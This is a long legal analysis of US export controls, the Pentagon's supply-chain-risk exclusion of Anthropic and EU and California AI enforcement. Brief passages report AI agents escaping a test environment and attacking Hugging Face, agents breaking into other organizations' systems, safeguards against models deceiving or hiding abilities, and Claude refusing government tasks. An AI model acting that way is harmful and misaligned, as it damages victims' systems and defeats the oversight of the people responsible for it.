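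The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817, covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". But the text reproduced by FindLaw applies those controls only to technologies that the government has already identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. A developer would ask when frontier models had gone through that process. The government might point to November 2018, when the Commerce Department asked for comments on a list of emerging technologies that included AI, but asking whether to control a broad field is very different from identifying two models in it.

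The department also cannot use Section 4817, the provision that Lutnick cited, to control the "informational materials" that are exempt from the president's emergency economic powers. Congress wrote that exemption into Section 4817, although Harvard Law Review treats it as a limit that export-control law lacks. A developer could therefore argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials under Section 4817 too.

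Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, the maximum penalties depend on whether the violation was willful. For a willful violation, a court can fine a company or person up to $1 million and imprison an individual for up to 20 years. It must also order a convicted violator to forfeit property used in the violation and the proceeds from it. An executive who kept a model running for foreign users after reading Lutnick's letter could hardly claim to be unaware of the order.

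Civil penalties don't require willfulness. For each violation, the department can fine a company up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The adjusted figure was about $374,000 in 2025 and stayed there in 2026 because the White House budget office canceled that year's increase, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains. If the department counted a thousand foreign users as a thousand violations, the maximum would be about $374 million. The department can also bar a company from exporting any controlled item. It must offer the company a formal hearing before imposing any of these civil penalties.

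### Weights, outputs and access

The provisions that Lutnick cited apply only to exports and similar transfers. Even if they could support a worldwide ban, the order's legality depends partly on whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question and Fable answers it.

Export law covers both sending an item out of the country and "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats a deemed export as an export to that person's home country, so showing a controlled chip design to a French colleague in California counts as an export to France. The colleague's nationality usually matters, because many items need a license for China but not for France. Nationality made no difference under Lutnick's letter, which required a license for every country.

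The government's case is strongest for the weights, since a copy of them is in effect a copy of the model. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export controls, and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued a rule that put the weights of some models on the control list. The Commerce Department announced four months later that it was abandoning the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

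Ordinary users never receive the weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls. An order limited to weights would have kept foreign employees from accessing them and left the models available to the public.

Anthropic could also have invoked an exception for published software. Harvard Law Review describes this as a plausible argument because so many people were using Fable. The argument looks weak for the model's weights, which Anthropic never published even though it let the public use the model.

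A model's outputs do reach the user. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, which include some cyberattack tools. Rozenshtein says this definition arguably covers a model's answers. On that reading, if Fable wrote a working component of such a tool for someone in another country, Anthropic would have sent that person controlled information, much as if an engineer had emailed it.

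This theory fits a few dangerous answers much better than the rest, since most users want help with an essay or a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein says that to justify cutting off every foreigner, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. That leads back to the dispute over the jailbreak. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not mention outputs or specify which controlled items the models might help someone build.

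The remaining theory is that access itself is an export, even if the user only ever sees harmless answers. The order depended most on this theory, which has the least support in existing law. The bureau had long advised that selling computing power over the internet is not an export, because the seller doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. In a 2016 rule, it also explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology to anyone. A Fable user sees an answer and learns nothing about the model's weights or design.

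The government's best reply relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If enough access lets a rival copy much of what a model can do, perhaps access does release the technology. Anthropic had made this easier to argue by repeatedly warning that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were distilling its models.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which a computer runs. An expert can sometimes recover source code from object code with great effort, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing object code a release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable a release.

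Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible and the Harvard Law Review considers it strained, but they disagree less than this suggests, because both doubt that remote use of a model is an export. Rozenshtein thinks export law gives the government a respectable argument for controlling weights and some outputs. A court could agree with him and still strike down an order that cut off every foreign user.

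### Compliance and the Legion lawsuit

Anthropic told its customers that it disagreed with the order, but it complied the same evening and then negotiated. As with the 2023 reporting order, compliance doesn't show that the order was lawful, because Anthropic had other reasons to comply. Its employees could have faced prison for defying the order. The company, last valued at more than $900 billion, had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public weeks earlier, and a prosecution for export crimes would have been hard to explain to investors. It was also already fighting the Pentagon in another case, and judges tend to give the government leeway on national security.

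The episode shows that the government can get a model switched off within hours by sending a letter, if the developer runs the model on its own servers and chooses to obey. It is weaker evidence of how a developer with more to lose would respond, because Anthropic could keep selling its other models. The order's published terms also left its American employees free to use Fable and Mythos inside the company and to work on their successors.

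Quick compliance also may not have prevented any harm. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, an attacker could have switched to it that evening.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company and Anthropic customer, brought the lawsuit that might have tested the order. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, saying it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that a chatbot's answers were informational materials, and it asked the judge to throw out the order.

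Legion had a stronger position than a customer who loses a model because of an informal request, since it could point to a written order. The government could still have argued that Lutnick had restricted only foreigners and that Anthropic had chosen to cut off Americans too. Legion would have answered that a total shutdown was the predictable result of the order, and courts often accept predictability as a sufficient link between a government action and the harm that follows.

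According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge had to decide it. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process."

Courts sometimes hear a dispute that has already ended if the same thing could happen again to the same party and would always end too soon for a ruling. An eighteen-day order is short enough, but Legion would have had to keep paying lawyers to argue about a model it could use again, and to show that it was likely to lose access the same way again. The government can therefore avoid a ruling by lifting an order early, and nothing that happened in June would stop it from sending another letter on the same theory.

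### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill that would resolve much of the question about access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, five months before the letter. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill's supporters were worried about Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in overseas data centers.

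The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department regulate "remote access" to an item as well as its export. Under the bill, a foreign person has remote access when using a controlled item over a network from a different location, provided the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. If a model's weights count as a controlled item, this would cover a foreigner who sends prompts to the model, whether from abroad or from within the United States. The department would no longer have to claim that the user had received any technology.

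The bill weakens the case for the June order. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau had urged Congress to pass it, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The government could say that Congress often confirms powers an agency already has, but it would be awkward to tell a judge that the department had always been able to control remote access when it had asked Congress for permission to do so.

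The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Even if it became law, it might not prevent another surprise like the one in June, because it would require the department to keep congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, and a letter to a single company is arguably not a regulation.

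In November, without waiting for the Senate, the department issued a rule that requires licenses for certain chips and servers when foreign data centers use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. WilmerHale questions whether existing law authorizes all of it. The rule covers hardware, so it leaves open whether Anthropic exports anything when Fable answers a foreigner's question. It also gives the department another power to send license-requirement letters, and a company that challenged one could finally get a court to rule on how far export law applies to remote use.

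## Exclusion from government contracts

As a customer, a government can demand terms that it couldn't require by regulation. No federal statute obliges an AI developer to let the military use its model for every lawful purpose, but the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, can refuse to buy from a developer that won't agree. The Supreme Court recognized in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, like a private business, may choose whom it deals with.

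If the government refuses to buy from a company, the company loses one customer. Officials can go further and debar the company from federal contracts, but they ordinarily have to give it notice and a chance to respond. They can also designate a company a supply-chain risk without taking those steps. The designation lets an agency exclude the company's products from its own systems and from contractors' work for the agency. When the Pentagon used this power against Anthropic in March 2026, Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use, from September 2025.

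A designation affects other companies through clauses in their contracts. The National Law Review explains that one standard clause forbids contractors to provide or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". If a maker of aircraft parts writes its software with a tool built on Claude, it may have to find out where it uses the tool, report this and switch to another. It's less clear whether it would have to do so if only its accounting department used Claude. A company whose staff and computers serve both military and civilian customers may find it simplest to drop Claude altogether, so Anthropic could lose sales that the government had no power to forbid.

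### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

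That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

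Officials thought the law, not a supplier's terms of service, should decide what the military may do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. He took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage terms.

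Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or the government might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was indispensable.

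Whether the second threat was lawful depended on what the government wanted Anthropic to do. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the government had a respectable case for demanding the existing model on new contract terms, because the Defense Production Act lets the president set conditions when he allocates services. It argues that an order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, partly because it might force Anthropic to express values it rejected. But Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's mind.

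Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Several civilian agencies blocked Claude the same day.

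The paperwork came afterward. On March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo explaining the risk, and on March 3 Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1. He also extended the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

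### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under one of the statutes must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The two courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
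| Conduct covered | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Less intrusive measures | Hegseth never properly considered them | Hegseth could reasonably choose a "clean break" |
| Hearing Anthropic first | Required, because there was no emergency | Not required, because the matter was urgent |
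| Free speech | The government retaliated for Anthropic's public criticism | The contract dispute, not the criticism, caused the exclusion |
| Outcome | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the government, 2–1 |

Lin concluded that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Michael's memo warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

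The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She also found that the wrong official had assessed the risk. Pentagon rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

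For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving it would have done the same without those statements. Lin pointed to Hegseth's post, which accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and to Michael's complaint that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The measures came a day after Amodei's public statement, whereas Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

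The government replied that a silent refusal would have created the same risk, and that it wouldn't have kept negotiating if Anthropic's speech had been the problem. Lin thought the cordial negotiations supported Anthropic, because they suggested that officials could tolerate its bargaining position but wanted to punish its public criticism. The government didn't defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity and conceded that no statute authorized it.

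Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had still given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

The D.C. Circuit majority took that uncertainty much more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". A developer that trains a model to decline certain tasks is manipulating it in this sense, even if it does so openly and for good reasons.

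According to MeriTalk, Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. He cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users, and a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The refusal in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version made for national-security work.

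The courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that the limits in the Pentagon's terms were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Lin's description fits a model the Pentagon has already installed, since that model doesn't change. Katsas's concern makes more sense for the next model, which Anthropic could train to refuse more. The Pentagon can test for refusals before installing it, though tests can't cover every situation in a war. But any AI supplier would pose this problem, because every developer shapes its model's behavior through training.

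Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only deliberate subversion through deception. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

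Her reading avoids making those earlier words redundant. Under Katsas's reading, almost any sabotage of a product would also count as manipulating it. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law after using "an adversary" in the older one. But the National Law Review points out that the majority's reading could cover an ordinary software company that is able to cut off customers for not paying.

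Because the statutes are worded differently, the courts could disagree about whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk without contradicting each other. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. The courts' disagreement about free speech is harder to reconcile, because Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day over the same dispute. In April, the appeals judges had already identified Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the exclusion, in an order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September, the majority added that the Pentagon had never retaliated during Anthropic's years of advocacy on AI safety.

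The rulings differ partly because the courts reviewed different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion, while Lin also reviewed broader measures that made a housing regulator stop using Claude and kept a defense contractor from using it for civilian work. A buyer might well remove a product from its own systems because the seller refused an essential term, but that doesn't explain the broader measures. Lin also found that the Pentagon's own designation under Section 3252 was retaliation, however, so the courts still disagree about why Hegseth acted.

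Lin's injunction remains in force, but the National Law Review advises contractors to keep treating the Section 4713 exclusion as binding. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

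On November 20, before the full court had decided whether to take the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Requests for the full court to take a case usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also thought this one had a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with California.

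### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

If Hegseth's threat was meant to make Anthropic drop its two restrictions, it failed. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk because it wouldn't let the Pentagon do what it needed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He gave battlefield management and weapons development as examples of prohibited uses. Those examples are broader than the two prohibitions at issue in Lin's court, and he didn't explain the difference.

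The direct loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size, since its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. It is unclear whether the Pentagon formally ended its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon canceled them, but the government told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

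Anthropic was more concerned about the effect on other customers. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made this forecast for its lawsuit, and neither court determined its actual losses.

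Anthropic kept growing. The government cited April and June reports of rising revenue, and the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen sharply since the exclusion. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19 after raising $81.3 billion, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. That sum was about 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement.

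Lin gave the growth little weight because she had temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. The broader ban had been in effect for only four weeks, so the growth does not show that it would have been harmless. But the Pentagon's exclusion under Section 4713 stayed in force. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it on April 8, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic grew despite that exclusion, so it could evidently afford to lose the Pentagon's business.

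The government also undercut its own sanction by continuing to use Anthropic's technology. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The six-month phase-out partly explains this, since the military couldn't replace Claude immediately. It's harder to explain why the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's newer model for cybersecurity work, in April. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was a separate matter because of its ability to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Exclusion is less of a threat to a company whose product the government can't easily get elsewhere.

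### Pressure on other suppliers

Hegseth may have wanted to influence other companies as well as Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had set out to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defense contractors to see. If so, the Pentagon could lose Anthropic as a supplier and still get what it wanted from the rest of the industry.

Other developers accepted broader terms. Rozenshtein wrote on February 25 that other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had also agreed to them for classified work. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the government cut ties with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", so OpenAI may have kept some safeguards, although Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

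It is hard to credit the designation for these agreements, because most of them came before it and OpenAI had probably been negotiating before February 27. The January policy and the prospect of large contracts may have been enough to secure the agreements. Some companies may also have had no objection, since Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

There is better evidence that the designation frightened contractors. Several of their trade associations told Lin that members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and feared that the government could do the same to them without any findings or process. Some still spoke publicly. The associations made these statements in a public court filing, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But the employees were speaking for themselves, and a company risks much less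 by signing a brief than by refusing a contract term.

Anthropic's experience is also a poor guide to what a smaller company would do. A start-up that sells mostly to the military could lose nearly all its revenue if the Pentagon excluded it, and might not survive long enough to win in court. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the company's lawyers would have to warn it that open, good-faith restrictions could be grounds for exclusion. Anthropic made this point in its request for a rehearing, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

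## Laws backed by fines in Europe and the American states

Exclusion from government contracts threatens only companies that want them, but a statute backed by fines applies to any company that meets its definitions, even one that has never sold anything to a government. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are already in effect as statutes of this kind. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

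| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can face a fine | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers with a model above 10^26 training operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Developers that meet the same two tests |
| Main duty | Document the model, follow copyright law and summarize the training data; assess and reduce any systemic risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
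| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Enforcement record | Information requests since August 2026 | A watchdog's public accusation against OpenAI in February 2026 | None before the law takes effect |

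Illinois, which adopted the same two tests, also had nothing to enforce in 2026.

The maximum European fine rises with a company's turnover once turnover passes €500 million, the point at which 3% of turnover exceeds €15 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €600 million. California's maximum is the same for a developer with $600 million in revenue as for one with $60 billion. The Commission can also act against the model itself, whereas the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for monetary penalties.

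### A European case, step by step

Suppose a developer sells a model in Europe, and security researchers report that it can break into hospital networks with little human help. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, would probably start with Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it request the documents the developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must set a deadline and warn that the developer could be fined for a false or incomplete answer.

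The developer replies that its own tests found no serious danger. If the AI Office finds the reply inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through an API or deeper technical means, including the source code. It can also open an evaluation because it suspects a systemic risk, especially if the act's scientific panel has formally alerted it. The panel has 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

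Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal generally stops new people from getting a product, while a recall also covers people who already have it. The difference is small for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can cut off every user at once.

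The developer might offer its own remedy, such as blocking certain requests and paying outside testers to check the block. The Commission can make that commitment legally binding and close the case. Many cases would probably end this way, because the Commission gets a safeguard without a long court fight and the developer keeps its product on sale.

If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

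The Commission doesn't have to go through all these stages in order. If a developer never published a summary of its training data, the Commission could fine it without evaluating the model. It can also fine a developer for ignoring an information request or denying access for an evaluation, so a developer can't safely stall at the beginning.

The Commission therefore has a procedure that legislators designed for AI models, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lacked when he restricted Anthropic's models in June. But his letter took effect at once, while a European case could involve months of deadlines, consultations and hearings.

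### The first information requests

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, and it used them within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mätzler is a lawyer for model providers, so he was in a good position to know when the requests arrived. The later date may come from the Commission's publicity, since its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn the weekend of August 29.

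One set of requests covered the safety and security of models, independent evaluations, and how providers monitor their models after release. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties. The other set went to companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

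News reports may have overstated the size of the safety inquiry. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) presented requests to more than thirty companies as following a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers. Arab48 also described the thirty-odd replies as concerning safety and security. But according to Mondaq, the more than thirty companies were those asked about copyright and training data. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, so outsiders can't easily check.

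It makes sense that the AI Office began with missing summaries, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. Judging whether a developer has properly tested a model for dangerous abilities takes expertise and access. The office had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, which suggests it was still building the expertise for harder cases.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking a reply was optional. According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request when the office is investigating certain AI systems rather than the models beneath them, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 lists failure to comply with an information request as a ground for a fine, so a provider that ignored a request because it was called "simple"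 would be taking a considerable risk.

On September 11, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

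By October 11, the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies, including some from China, according to Arab48. An information request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. The requests show that the AI Office will use its powers quickly against a large group of companies, but they reveal little about how it would handle one powerful developer that refused to cooperate.

### What signing the code of practice changes

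The AI Act describes many duties in general terms. For example, it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify which tests are sufficient. The EU had independent experts draft a code of practice to fill in the details, and published it on July 10, 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

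Signing the code is voluntary and doesn't change a company's legal duties, but it does change how the company shows that it complies. A signatory can point to the measures in the code, and the Commission will mainly check whether it follows them. Other companies have to show that their own methods satisfy the act, and the Commission has warned them to expect more requests for information and access. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

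Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the code's signatories. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company can therefore accept the parts of the code it finds tolerable and defend its own approach to the rest, although it then has more to explain.

Signing also carries some risk for a developer, because it gives officials specific promises to compare with the company's conduct. Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework for managing severe risks and reports to the AI Office on how it applied the framework to each model. In California, a developer violates the law by breaking its own framework, but breaking a promise made under the code isn't automatically a violation of the AI Act. The code is a way of demonstrating compliance, and the company could try to show that it met its duty by other means.

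### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

Under SB 53, large developers write their own frameworks, but each framework must explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks and must cover matters such as the security of the model's weights and risks from internal use. The law defines catastrophic risks as certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. It sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains the change.

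The first public dispute about this arrangement arose about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out its safety rules.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then said that the framework required special safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

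OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. In its view, the safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, citing indirect tests and the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

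This defense was awkward because OpenAI released the clarification with the product. If the original framework required the safeguards, a sentence in a safety report might not have removed the requirement, because under SB 53 a developer that changes its framework must publish the modified version and justify the change. OpenAI would answer that it had only explained what the framework already meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

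Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this. The Midas Project argued that the company therefore couldn't prove its case, and pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Those scores are relevant, but they show only that the earlier model did better than its rivals, not that either model had reached the threshold in OpenAI's framework, particularly if OpenAI never defined that threshold precisely.

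The ambiguity might help OpenAI more against a charge of misleading statements than against a charge of breaking its framework. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially misleading statements about their compliance, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalty for failing to follow the framework has no such exception, so a judge could accept that OpenAI honestly believed its own interpretation and still find that it had broken the framework.

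Nolan reported that a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. Since the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove several violations to reach that amount. It might count the missing safeguards and a misleading statement about them separately. But the statute doesn't specify how to count violations when a developer breaks several promises with one release.

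Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project could not take its accusation to court. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its staff were still preparing for this kind of work. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

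Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The law does require little, which also explains why a violation can be hard to prove. The state can check whether a developer ran a particular test it promised to run before every release, but a promise to use expert judgment is very hard to break. SB 53 may therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, unless the attorney general also takes action against frameworks that are too vague to meet the law's requirements.

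### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California did sue OpenAI in 2026, but over a different event, a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. On November 16, Attorney General Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in a state court in San Francisco.

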